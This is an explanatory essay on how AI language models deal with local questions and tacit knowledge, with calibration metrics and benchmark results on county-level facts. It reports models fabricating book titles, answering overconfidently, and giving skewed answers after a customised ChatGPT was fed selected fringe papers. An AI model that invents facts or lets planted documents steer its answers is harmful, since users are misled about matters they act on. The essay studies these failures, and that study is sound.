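# How AI models should signal what they do not know when they give local advice

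## What local advice requires a model to know

A local question is one whose right answer depends on the circumstances of one place, organisation or community. People put such questions to AI models, which here means large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that learn from very large collections of text. The text needed to answer a chemistry question exists in thousands of copies, but the fact that decides a local question may be held in one filing cabinet or only in the memory of a few residents. A model's answers to both can read equally smoothly. How a model should signal that it lacks information depends first on what information is missing.

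Three questions can stand for the rest. Will the zoning board grant this variance? Is this roofing contractor reliable? Is this street quiet and safe at night? A good answer to any of them draws on knowledge of five sorts:

- what somebody has published;
- what exists in writing but is hard to find;
- what people say aloud and nobody writes down;
- what a person learns only by being there;
- what has changed since the model's training ended.

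The sorts overlap, since a recent change may also be an unwritten one, but each calls for a different remedy.

### The zoning board

A zoning ordinance limits what an owner may build on a plot, and a variance is permission to depart from it. *Decoding Land Use Discretion* (Infranca, 2025) gives the general American rule that a local board may grant a variance when applying the ordinance rigidly would impose a unique hardship on that particular owner. Published material on zoning and variances is plentiful. Most large cities put their zoning maps and application forms online, and the state of New Hampshire's handbook, *The Board of Adjustment in NH* (2025), takes board members through six steps: the application, notices to neighbours, a public hearing, findings of fact, a statement of reasons and the decision. A model can learn from this material and explain the hardship test correctly.

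The legal test of hardship is a poor guide to whether a zoning board will grant a variance. Infranca recounts a Philadelphia hearing where a neighbour worried about rats said, correctly, that variances were for hardships. The board's chair, a delicatessen owner named David Auspitz, told her that somebody had given her bad information and that she should "just stick to rats". Infranca complains more broadly that many boards pay much less attention to the legal standard than to whatever the few people at the hearing raise. CommonWealth Beacon's *Zoning variances are out of control in Boston* describes a study of about 200 applications in that city. The board granted around 90% of them and rarely made any finding about hardship. Its members were influenced more by sympathy for applicants facing a very restrictive code and by their own policy preferences.

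Records that would show how a zoning board tends to rule often exist, but they are scattered and vary in form. An appendix to Infranca (2025) covers the largest US cities one by one. Los Angeles links each case to a detailed determination letter. Chicago's minutes give a short description, the outcome and the vote. Dallas's minutes include long staff analyses but no analysis by the board. In New York, people must request case files at the board's office, and the online search portal covers only applications from 1916 to 1997. Houston has no zoning, so a question about its zoning board has a false premise. Elsewhere, someone has to request the records and count the decisions. In *Revere ZBA's Nearly 90% Approval Rate Warrants a Closer Look*, Kelley could report that figure for a Massachusetts city because the city clerk supplied five years of decisions.

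Even a complete record of a board's earlier decisions would not settle how it will decide the next case. The New York State Bar Association's *Effective Weapon or Blunt Tool* gives "it depends" as the answer to how much weight those decisions carry. Refusing one owner what similar owners received does not by itself prove that the board acted arbitrarily. A ruling published by the New York Courts describes boards' discretion as broad, and judges will overturn a decision only on narrow grounds, such as when a board merely gave in to generalised community pressure.

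Much of what influences a local body is spoken. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) collected 1,567 council meetings from seven US cities, about 2,600 hours of audio, and had to separate the voices with software before classifying the speakers. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) reports that California council meetings average about 30 speakers, nearly half of them members of the public, and that land use and zoning produce close votes markedly more often than other subjects do. Both papers deal with councils. A zoning board is smaller, and the neighbourhood meeting before its hearing may leave no recording.

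A model also needs to know what regulars learn by attending meetings, such as whose objections the members take seriously or what it means when the chair stops asking questions. Owens and Brueggemann surveyed local governments in North Carolina about variances. They treated who the applicant or opponent was and whether neighbours appeared as possible influences alongside the merits of the case, though an ordinance covers neither.

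Boards also change. Auspitz's remark appeared in a 2007 magazine profile, so a model that relied on it would be describing the board of nearly twenty years ago. Even one member's absence can decide an application where a variance needs more than a simple majority. Minutes from Guilford County, North Carolina, record a 2026 meeting at which only four of the five members were present. The chair offered both applicants a postponement, and both chose to go ahead. A model trained before that meeting could have no record of the absence.

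### The roofer and the street

The published information about a roofing contractor consists of a website, customer reviews and, in places that license roofers, an entry in a register. Building permits, failed inspections and small-claims judgments are also recorded, but often in a county database that a person has to search by name. The clerk at the builders' merchant has an opinion of a firm that pays its bills late, but shares it only in conversation. Only a customer who was at home knows what the crew did when it found rotten boards under the old shingles, and nobody knows whether the flashing holds until a winter or two has passed. By then the good foreman may have left, or the founder may have sold the company along with its name and reviews. Reliability also depends on the job, since a crew that is excellent on plain asphalt roofs may never have worked with slate.

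A street is less well documented than it looks. Crime maps, property listings and street-level photographs are all public, but a crime map counts only what people reported, usually at an approximate location, and the photographs nearly always show the street by day. Noise complaints, reports of faulty street lamps and applications for late alcohol licences are in municipal files. Residents warn each other about the dog at number 14 or the shortcut to avoid. Anyone who has spent a night there knows about the lorry that delivers at four in the morning, but no source records it. An older answer can also be wrong because a bar opened last month.

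Even identifying a street can be hard. The political scientist James C. Scott describes a road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut, in his Cato Unbound essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010). People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several other nearby towns have their own Durham Road. The official name, Route 77, is for outsiders. If a user types the local name, a model will understand less from it than a neighbour would.

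### Four accounts of what outsiders lack

Much of this missing knowledge is easy to put into words. The economist Friedrich Hayek described it in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an argument against central economic planning. He contrasted scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules, with "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include the estate agent, whose knowledge is almost entirely of temporary opportunities, and the shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers. Hayek argued that such knowledge cannot reach a planner as statistics, because a statistician has to lump together items that differ in location or quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. He concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". In the three running questions, the empty board seat, the foreman who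 left and the new bar are facts of this kind. Anyone who knows them could state them in a sentence, but they stay out of reach because few people know them and they soon go out of date.

Hayek thought that prices convey some of this knowledge in condensed form, and a low rent may likewise reflect a noisy street. But a tenant cannot tell from the rent that the noise comes from a lorry. Hayek considered it efficient for prices to leave out such details, since buyers of tin need not know why it has become scarce, but someone who wants advice about one bedroom window needs them.

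Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, or cannot, even if they are willing to share it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi began *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gives the example of recognizing a face. We can pick out an acquaintance at a glance, though almost any description of them would fit millions of other people. The British police of the time kept a file of 550 facial features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, but even then the result served only as one clue among others. Polanyi's explanation is that we rely on particulars while attending to the whole, and lose the whole if we switch our attention to the parts. A resident can sense in this way that something is wrong on a street tonight. She crosses over first and notices afterwards, if at all,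 that the corner shop had closed early. Polanyi accepted that study can bring some of the particulars to light, but denied that a list of them would add up to the skill.

Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for practical skill fitted to a setting that keeps changing. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he illustrates it with the harbour pilot. A captain who can cross an ocean hands the ship to a pilot at the harbour mouth, because the pilot knows that port's currents, shifting sandbars and unmarked reefs. Most of that knowledge would be useless in the next port. Scott counts politics among the activities that demand a lot of mētis. In the zoning question, a lawyer who has appeared before one board for twenty years has this kind of skill and knows, for example, when to offer a smaller porch. The roofer's judgement of how wind comes off a particular hill is also mētis.

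Scott also writes that an insurer with a large fleet can rely on the probability of accidents, whereas a sailor cares about a single voyage. A model that knows Boston's 90% approval rate is in the insurer's position, but the homeowner who asks cares about a single application. In the Cato Unbound essay, Scott adds that an outsider in an unfamiliar community depends on a "local tracker" and, with no independent check, can be manipulated by that guide. A model faces the same risk when it relies on a contractor's website or on a user who describes only one side of a quarrel with the neighbours.

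The sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge by the reason it stays tacit. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, sums up the scheme:

- **Relational tacit knowledge** is tacit "for no deep reason". People keep secrets, or it does not occur to them that someone else needs to be told.
- **Somatic tacit knowledge** is held in the body, as with balance on a bicycle. Science could in principle spell it out, though the rider cannot.
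- **Collective tacit knowledge** belongs to a group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. Collins sees no way to make it explicit "as far as we can foresee".

A single roofing job can involve all three kinds of knowledge. The merchant's clerk who says nothing about unpaid bills has relational knowledge. The roofer who feels a soft board underfoot is using somatic knowledge. Knowing what local people accept as a decent job is collective knowledge, as is the boards' sense of what makes a building "in keeping" with its neighbourhood. Collins similarly argues that a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but the society that eats the bread judges how far a loaf may depart from the ideal. He also stresses that the three kinds usually occur together, and that they feel alike to a person who lacks them because acquiring any of them takes contact with somebody who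 has it.

For his own first case, in the 1970s, Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (Thornton, 2013) quotes his finding that no scientist succeeded with written sources alone, and that everyone who did succeed had been in personal contact with someone who had the knowledge. A particular wire had to be short, and early builders got it right by copying existing machines, without knowing that the length mattered. Thornton objects that this cannot be tacit *knowledge* if nobody knew it. This matters for local advice because asking the right person may still not reveal the fact on which success depends.

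Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, makes a different objection, calling the relational kind an "interloper". If I know something and do not tell you, it is explicit knowledge for me and ignorance for you. This seems right as philosophy, though Collins claims only that secrets are tacit relative to particular circumstances and relationships, as Lynch (2013) summarises his account in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*. The category is still useful here because a model is in the position of the person who has not been told. Relational gaps are the ones a phone call can close, so it helps to know when a gap is relational.

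### What reaches a model, and what "disembodied" means

A language model gets information from training, tools and the user. Developers train it on a vast body of text, and increasingly on images and sound, up to a cut-off date. Many models can also search the web or query a map while writing an answer, and users can supply information, including photographs and documents. Training works best for information that many people have published, while search can reach newer pages and some obscure ones. For knowledge that has not been written down, the model depends on someone describing it, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much tacit knowledge a description can convey.

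Writers often call such systems disembodied, but a model may take in more than text, and its lack of a body matters less than its lack of a history of dealings with a place. Collins, in a passage that Taber quotes, wanted to "demote the body and promote society" in accounts of what knowledge is, and local knowledge fits his view. For example, a housebound woman who has lived on a street for thirty years may judge what it is like at night better than an athlete who moved in last week. She has formed expectations about the street, acted on them and found some of them wrong, and her neighbours have corrected others.

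A model with search, images and a map has no personal history with a place. It has not, for example, hired a local roofer and gone back in the spring to check the gutters. A photograph shows it one moment, chosen by someone else. An assistant that keeps notes from earlier conversations builds up a history with the user, but not with the place. One that can email the city clerk may fill a particular gap in its knowledge, as any sensible outsider would.

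### Measuring confidence

A model that cannot have the history can still state a suitable level of confidence in its answers, and a few standard measures show whether it does. For example, a model that answers ten local questions with 90% confidence each time and gets six right was overconfident on those questions.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. Here the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Ten answers make a small sample, but a model whose 90% really meant 90% would get six or fewer right only about 1.3% of the time, if the questions were independent. Expected calibration error (ECE) extends the comparison to mixed confidence levels. The tester sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its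 size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

With a single group the result is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3, on a scale where 0 is perfect.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. At 90% confidence, the six right answers contribute 0.1² each and the four wrong ones 0.9² each, so the score is (0.06 + 3.24) ÷ 10 = 0.33. A model that assigned 50% confidence to every answer, indicating complete uncertainty, would have done better on these ten questions, with a score of 0.25.

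Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Every answer had 90% confidence, so every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Lowering every figure to 60% would fix the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.5. A more useful model might state 80% confidence on five of the questions and get four right, and 40% on the other five and get two right.

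| Stated confidence (six of ten right) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all ten | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five, 40% on five | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, and it depends on discrimination. If the model in the bottom row withheld its five weaker answers, its answer rate (the share of questions that get a substantive answer) would fall to 50%. Its accuracy on the questions it still answered would rise from 60% to 80%, but users would miss two right answers. A model that abstains below some confidence threshold but has the same confidence in every answer must answer all ten questions or none.

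Zoning cases show how much one local fact can add. WHYY's *Meet the broken system costing your neighborhood its voice* reports on variance requests in Bella Vista, a Philadelphia neighbourhood, from mid-2014 through 2017. The board granted all 34 that the neighbourhood did not oppose and 13 of the 17 that its zoning committee said it had opposed by letter. A model that gave all 51 applicants a 92% chance of approval would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.07, but it would have told them nothing about their own cases (AUROC 0.5). If the model had also known about the letters, and had given a 100% chance where there was none and 76% where there was one, the AUROC would have been 0.86. That estimate is optimistic because it uses the same 51 cases to set the percentages and to test them, and it rests on only four refusals. The committee members knew before each hearing whether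 they had written a letter, but a model would have had to find it in the file or ask.

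## Whether tacit knowledge can reach a system trained on text

The Bella Vista committee's letters were written down, but experts pass on much of what they know only in conversation. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), the sociologist Harry Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne argue that language models have no access to this knowledge. They base the argument on how physicists work and then extend it to every kind of knowledge. If it also holds for zoning boards and roofers, a model's trouble with local questions depends more on what people write down than on how capable the model is.

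### A paper that physicists chose to ignore

Collins spent 45 years among the physicists who detect gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in spacetime. He sent a small group of them a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard detector design, and asked whether they would follow it up. One respondent praised the text, equations and figures, and added, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." The physicists still recognised it as a fringe paper and did not study it further.

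Collins asked the physicists why, and combined their answers with his own knowledge of the field in a list of eight reasons. Some concerned reputation: the physicists had never heard of the journal or the author, the author had accomplished little, and the same few people seemed to write for the journal and cite one another. Other reasons relied on intuitive recognition. Something about the style was off, and the paper resembled a familiar kind of attack on relativity whose time had passed. Collins supplied the first reason on the list, that years of training had steered the physicists towards some journals and assumptions and away from others.

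The argument that Collins and Thorne build on this case has five steps:

1. Experts decide what to take seriously mostly on grounds that they have not written down.
2. They learn those grounds by taking part in small, closed groups, chiefly through talk.
3. A language model learns from writing and takes no part in those conversations.
4. New knowledge circulates as talk before anyone writes it down.
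5. A model is therefore least secure where knowledge is new, and becomes more secure as a consensus reaches print.

Two tests directly support the second half of step 5. In April 2025 Collins and Thorne asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, a question on which the scientific literature is large and settled. Every model correctly answered that they do not. In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026), two physicists marked ChatGPT 5.1 on established questions about gravitational waves and a physical constant, mostly giving it between 6 and 10 out of 10.

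The case supports a weaker claim than step 1. A program could look up an author's publications or count how often a journal's contributors cite each other. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might reach similar verdicts from written sources alone. But they argue that a reader who judged ideas by how often they appear in print would reject every new one, whereas physicists sometimes consider a wild claim because they respect the person making it. Their example is Joe Weber, who claimed that his type of detector was orders of magnitude more sensitive than others believed.

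The case also documents how people judge, so we can only infer what a model would do. Collins and colleagues came closer to testing that when they asked several models to write up an invented discovery, a black hole of 1,000 solar masses circling a neutron star of 10. Only one or two models pointed out that a neutron star cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses, and none pointed out that the detector could not have picked up so heavy a system, because the frequency of its waves would be too low. The models failed to check a premise, as a model would if it explained how to apply to Houston's zoning board, which does not exist. The facts they needed are in the physics literature, so access to the physicists' conversations was not the only possible remedy.

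### New tacit knowledge keeps arriving

Unwritten knowledge can later be written down, as happened with the need for a short wire in the laser that Collins studied. The laser needed a capacitor, a heavy component that stores electric charge. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench, but then the wire connecting it to the electrode would be too long and the laser would not work. People who had spent time with a successful group tended to copy its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode, which kept the wire short.

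A short wire has low inductance, so it does little to hold back a sudden surge of current. Once builders generally understood the problem in those terms, anyone could write down the rule. Collins and Thorne conclude that relational tacit knowledge, the kind that stays unstated for no deep reason, can become explicit. They also conclude that there is always more of it, because people at the frontier keep inventing practices that nobody has explained yet.

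Workers in a trade can also keep gaining unwritten knowledge as their older knowledge gets written down. Suppose roofers in one windy valley put extra nails in the lowest row of shingles because the firm that trained them always did. A storm strips several roofs that newcomers built, an inspector works out why, and the town adds a rule to its building code. A model can now learn the rule. Meanwhile, the crews have started installing solar panels and have found out which brackets leak, but none of them has written that down.

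### How well the argument fits a zoning board

Collins and Thorne say in a postscript that their argument applies to every kind of knowledge, though science is easier to study because its experts are well defined and work in tightly bounded groups. Parts of the argument fit a zoning board well, since members decide whose objections deserve attention much as physicists decide which papers to read. A new member learns to do this by sitting through hearings.

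Step 3 fits less well, because a zoning board does much of its talking in public. Researchers have already turned recordings of council meetings into data. Where a town posts videos of its hearings, software can transcribe them, and a model would need only the transcript to report what a member said last spring. A physicist's remark to a colleague over lunch is not recorded, so in this respect a text-trained system has better access to local government than to the laboratory.

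No camera records the alliances behind the votes. Two members may settle their positions on the phone, or one may owe the applicant's lawyer a favour. A reader could still suspect an alliance if the same two members voted together in 60 of 62 divided decisions, but the tally would not explain the alliance and would mislead as soon as the two fell out. In Collins's scheme, a secret of this kind is relational tacit knowledge. Unlike the physicists with their fringe paper, the people who hold it have a reason to hide it, so it may be harder to obtain than knowledge that is tacit for deeper reasons.

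People also have less reason to publish local knowledge than scientific knowledge. Physicists build careers by publishing, and their field maintains journals and online archives. Nobody rewards a roofing crew for publishing what it has learned about brackets, and a lawyer who understands how a zoning board's members think makes a living from being one of the few who do. Such knowledge may stay oral until the people who have it retire. A zoning board can be a hundred years old and still have almost nothing in print about how its members think, so Step 5's prediction that a model grows more secure as a subject matures may not hold for local knowledge.

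What residents do write can misrepresent the place. Collins (2024) points out in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that people with marginal views are often the most active online, and that the amount of text behind an opinion need not match its standing in society. One man who posts about crime every night can write most of the text about his street. His neighbours know how seriously to take him, but a model trained on his posts won't learn this unless someone has also written it down.

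### Assessing one's own expertise

Collins and Thorne also argue that language models lack humility, because they do not assess their own expertise before they assert something, as people do. They develop this idea in another paper, written with Paul Newbury and Rob Evans and summarised in Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026). The four argue that people acquire a "classroom sensibility" from an early age, which includes a sense of when the evidence is sufficient and when to admit uncertainty. They argue that models instead have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis for doing so.

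Collins had encountered this problem when he asked an early version of ChatGPT who he was. It listed six books, including one with a mistake in its title and the wrong date, one that did not seem to exist, and two whose titles were altered from books by other people. Collins attributes such inventions to a difference between how children and models learn. A child learns to tell true from false in a small group whose members trust each other and consistently call the same object by the same name, whereas a model starts with the internet, where every opinion is available and none has the backing of such a group.

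The claim is too strong as a general statement about models. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested 20 models of the GPT-3 generation and found some ability to recognise unanswerable questions, though much less than people have. The difference between how models are trained and how people are raised also doesn't show that models can't learn to admit uncertainty. Collins himself describes the later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers, as a kind of socialisation after the fact, and raters could use that stage to reward admissions of ignorance.

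For local questions, a model's self-assessment has to be specific. A lawyer may know zoning law thoroughly and also know that she has never appeared before the board in the next town. She can answer the legal question with confidence and suggest a colleague for questions about the board. A model that rates its knowledge of zoning as a whole would miss the difference between knowing the law and knowing the board.

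### Reasoning about what nobody has written

Collins and Thorne go further and argue that models seem to get cleverer only because people keep writing down more solutions. Their main experiment adapts a well-known puzzle. A contestant picks one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the others goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different box to show a goat and offers a switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning the car, from one third to two thirds. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse, when a goat might be worth more than a car, and asked whether the contestant should switch. In late April 2025, all 20 models they tested advised switching. All ten people whose answers they counted mentioned that the contestant might prefer the goat.

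That comparison somewhat overstates how well the people did. Fourteen replied, but Collins and Thorne excluded two who gave no explanation and two who disputed the original solution. Ten out of 14 is still far more than none out of 20. Later results have undermined their broader conclusion that models fail as soon as a question has no discussion in the written record, and that models match doctoral students at searching the literature but not at original thought. During 2026, AI models proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades and so had no written solution to absorb.

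Collins and Thorne accept that machines can contribute to fields whose rules are so settled that progress means solving set puzzles, and they might count mathematics as one of these fields. That reply would preserve their sociological argument, but they would have to give up their claim about original thought, since finding a proof that has eluded everyone is original work. Their argument about access does not depend on how well models reason, because even a system that can prove a hard theorem cannot deduce that a roofing firm's foreman left in March.

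The apocalypse puzzle remains a good pattern for local test questions, because one detail changes what the person wants. If a nurse who works nights asks whether a street is quiet, the answer should be mostly about the daytime. Collins and Thorne also describe "overshadowing", in which a model overlooks the details of a question because it resembles a much-discussed standard case. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, was asked for the chance that a cat would be alive when someone opened its box. It answered 50%, as in Schrödinger's thought experiment, although the cat was already dead when it went in. A model that has read thousands of pages about the hardship test for variances might likewise recite the test to a user who has just explained that the local board ignores it. Testing is needed to find out whether current models still do this.

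### Learning from recorded behaviour

Experts' actions can reveal what their explanations leave out. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this with mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They took 700 existing conversations with pupils in the first to fifth grades. Each conversation ends in a pupil's mistake and comes with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. The team gave 320 of these conversations to GPT-4o and asked it to work out how the experts were thinking. They compared the result with a three-step method that earlier researchers had developed from interviews with four expert tutors.

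Cho and colleagues then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics, gave them one of four guides or none, and had each reply to five mistakes. After exclusions, 456 participants remained. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The gap in the table is the expert's average score minus the novice's for the same conversation.

| Guidance given to novices | Participants | Gap to experts (points) |
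|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| Written by GPT-4o from conversations, in three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
| Articulated by expert tutors | 87 | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o from conversations, in any form | 91 | −0.09 |

The guide that GPT-4o wrote freely from the conversations reduced the gap by 0.52 points more than the experts' guidance did. About four fifths of this difference came from caring, and the two groups did not differ significantly on usefulness. The second step in GPT-4o's guide was for tutors to acknowledge the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies in that group opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The experts' version included encouragement as one of many options.

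An expert tutor could surely have said "praise the attempt first", so what the model recovered was closer to knowledge the interviews had obscured than to Polanyi's knowledge that we cannot put into words. In a separate test in which GPT-4o itself wrote the replies, general tips from university and college teaching pages scored about as high overall as the guide drawn from conversations, although the guide scored better on usefulness. Eight experienced tutors broadly agreed with GPT-4o's scoring, with a rank correlation of 0.71 overall and 0.54 for usefulness. The study measured the quality of replies over a short session, not whether any pupil learned more.

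Even with these limits, the experiment weakens step 3 of Collins and Thorne's argument. A model can learn something that a group's members leave unsaid without joining the group, if somebody has recorded enough of what they do. Given a few hundred hearing transcripts and their outcomes, a model might work out what sways a zoning board whose members all believe they are applying the hardship test. But when Cho and colleagues supplied only one to three conversations, the replies were unstable and no better than the experts'. The replies improved with more examples. A village that hears two contested variances a year would take a very long time to produce enough transcripts.

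A model can also ask people. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that questions one employee after another to find out what the columns in a company's data table mean. After each answer, it checks its description for gaps, and it follows up when someone recommends a colleague. In 864 simulations, it recovered the complete description 94.9% of the time, and it could do so without reaching the one specialist who had known everything at the start. However, language models played the employees, and each fact could be stated in a sentence. The result shows that an agent can collect scattered relational knowledge from informants who answer its questions, but a builders' merchant who wants to protect a customer may not answer.

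### Tacit knowledge in another sense

Some philosophers say that language models already have tacit knowledge, and they mean something different by it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses a definition by the philosopher Martin Davies, for whom tacit knowledge is a rule that a system does not store explicitly but that still causes its behaviour. Davies set three conditions:

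- **Semantic description:** the system's inputs and outputs mean something.
- **Causal systematicity:** inputs that share a meaning pass through a shared internal mechanism. One mechanism should produce "Paris" for every question about where the Eiffel Tower is, where a system that had merely memorised its answers would have a separate path for each wording.
- **Syntactic structure:** those inputs have some property in common that sends them to the shared mechanism.

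Davies thought that neural networks fail the third condition because they represent the same word differently in different contexts. Budding proposes a weaker version of the condition. Language models place inputs with similar meanings close together in a mathematical space, and Budding argues that this closeness can replace an identical property. The evidence for causal systematicity comes from an experiment in which researchers edited a model's internal record of the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Berlin. The model then also generated text saying that a person walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Editing one memorised answer would not have changed this related answer. Budding calls the evidence preliminary.

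Even if Budding is right, the location of the Eiffel Tower is a very public fact, tacit only in the way the network stores it. Collins uses "tacit" for what a community has not put into words, wherever it is stored. A model could have Davies's kind of tacit knowledge of every published rule about variances and still have no information about who on the board listens to whom. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) likewise concerns abilities inside the model that nobody can turn into a list of rules. Such abilities may help a model pick up an unstated pattern from transcripts, as GPT-4o did with the tutors, but only if someone has made those transcripts.

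### Contingent and permanent gaps

A gap in a model's knowledge is contingent if a record, a transcript or a conversation would close it, and permanent if it would remain however much people wrote down. Most of the gaps in the three running questions are contingent. The merchant's clerk could mention the unpaid bills, and a resident could describe the delivery lorry. Gaps in somatic knowledge are often contingent in practice too, because the customer needs to know whether the boards are rotten, and a moisture reading can show that without conveying how they feel underfoot.

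Collective tacit knowledge, such as a board's sense of what is "in keeping" with a street, is the kind most likely to stay permanently out of reach of a model trained on text. A model could use transcripts of how members have applied the phrase to forecast their next decision. But when an applicant proposes something the board has never seen, the members extend the standard as they decide, so no earlier record can contain their judgement. An experienced lawyer would also be forecasting that decision, although from better evidence.

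It is less certain that the gap is permanent for every kind of AI system. Collins holds that long immersion in a group's talk can substitute for practising its skills. He is not a physicist, but he has twice passed tests that required him to answer questions as a gravitational-wave physicist would. Collins and Thorne can therefore imagine a system that learns by listening to an expert community. They doubt this would be enough without a structured apprenticeship first, and they consider it dangerous to let models learn from uncontrolled speech. Their claim that the gap is permanent therefore applies to systems that learn from text, and they say future developments could overturn it.

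The two kinds of gap call for different statements from a model:

| What is missing | What could supply it | What the model should convey |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a neighbourhood committee has objected | The case file or the committee | Which fact is missing and whom to ask |
| What tends to sway this board | Many transcripts with outcomes, or a lawyer who appears there often | That its answer rests on the general rule, and what would improve it |
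| Which members have a private understanding | An insider willing to talk | That the public record may leave out the reasons for a vote |
| What the board will count as "in keeping" in a new kind of case | Only the board's decision | A forecast with its uncertainty, and that no document can settle it |

Whether documents can close a contingent gap also depends on who chose them. Collins and colleagues uploaded ten fringe papers on each of two physics topics to a customised ChatGPT and told it to treat them as authoritative. The answers remained fluent, but the physicists now gave them marks close to zero. Selecting the papers took about ten hours per topic. A property developer could skew an assistant's answers in the same way with a favourable traffic study and a few supportive letters, so a model that relies on supplied documents should state whose they are.

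A model can mislead a homeowner if it confuses records it has not seen with tacit knowledge that is not written down. If it says that only locals can know how the neighbourhood feels, the homeowner may never ask the committee for a letter that it would have sent the same day. If it suggests that the minutes would settle whether a glass extension is in keeping with its surroundings, the homeowner may spend a weekend finding them and end up more confident than anyone on the committee.

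## What models know about particular places

A tester who has a record can check whether a model has learned what it contains. Since late 2025, several research groups have done this for particular places. They found that the contingent gaps are large and depend more on the kind of fact than on the size of the place.

### A test on US counties

The most local of these tests concerns US counties. Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker (2026), in *LOCALBENCH*, assembled 14,782 questions about 526 counties in 49 states. The questions come from three sources:

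- Official statistics supplied 6,120 questions. They cover 34 indicators, such as the average journey to work, for 180 counties divided equally between urban, suburban and rural. Half ask for a figure and half compare two counties.
- Local Reddit forums supplied 4,000, from posts about events, culture and residents' concerns between January 2024 and March 2025.
- Local newspapers supplied 4,662, from articles of 2020 and 2021 about local government and civic life.

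One language model wrote the forum and newspaper questions from the source text, and another filtered them. One sample question asks which consulting firm was hired to evaluate Athens' zoning in June 2025.

The paper's 13 models are 11 distinct models plus repeat runs of two of them with web search. A grading model marked the answers to "narrative" questions, which have no numerical answer, and its marks matched those of human markers on 96% of a sample. Numerical answers counted as right if they were within 2% of the true figure.

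| Model | Narrative: accuracy | Narrative: answer rate | Numerical: accuracy | Numerical: answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 99.6% | 6.2% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 100% | 6.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 35.6% | 92.9% | 15.5% | 92.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 100% | 7.1% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 100% | 12.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 56.8% | 91.7% | 12.8% | 100% |

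The best results, both with search, were 56.8% on narrative questions and 15.5% on numerical ones. Even the low numerical scores may overstate what the models know. One of the 34 indicators is the median year in which homeowners moved in, and a 2% margin on 2010 is 40 years, so almost any guess would count as right.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both had 6.2% accuracy on numerical questions, but GPT-4.1 answered all of them and GPT-4o answered 39.8%. Whether GPT-4o gave fewer correct answers as a result depends on what the 6.2% measures. If it is a share of all questions, GPT-4o gave as many correct figures as GPT-4.1 and about 34 wrong ones per 100 questions, against 94 for GPT-4.1. If it is a share of the questions answered, GPT-4o gave only two or three correct figures per 100 questions and about 37 wrong ones. Either way, GPT-4o would have given users far fewer wrong numbers. Every other model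 in the study answered at least three quarters of the numerical questions. Models' reported confidence was at best loosely related to whether their answers were right.

### What search changed

Gao and colleagues report that web search improved Gemini's accuracy on narrative questions by 13.6 points, but their table shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 4.3 points, from 52.5% to 56.8%. They seem to have used the wrong baseline, since 13.6 points is the difference between Pro with search and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model that scored 43.2% without search. The same mistake would explain their reported gain of 5.3 points on numerical questions, where Flash scored 7.5% and Pro scored 12.8% both with and without search.

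The reported loss for GPT-4.1 does match the table. With search, its narrative accuracy fell by 11.4 points. It also left 7.1% of the questions unanswered, but those can explain at most 7.1 points of the fall. The rest must come from wrong answers to questions it had got right without search. Gao and colleagues suggest that models differ in how well they filter out poor local sources. On numerical questions, search more than doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy, but only to 15.5%.

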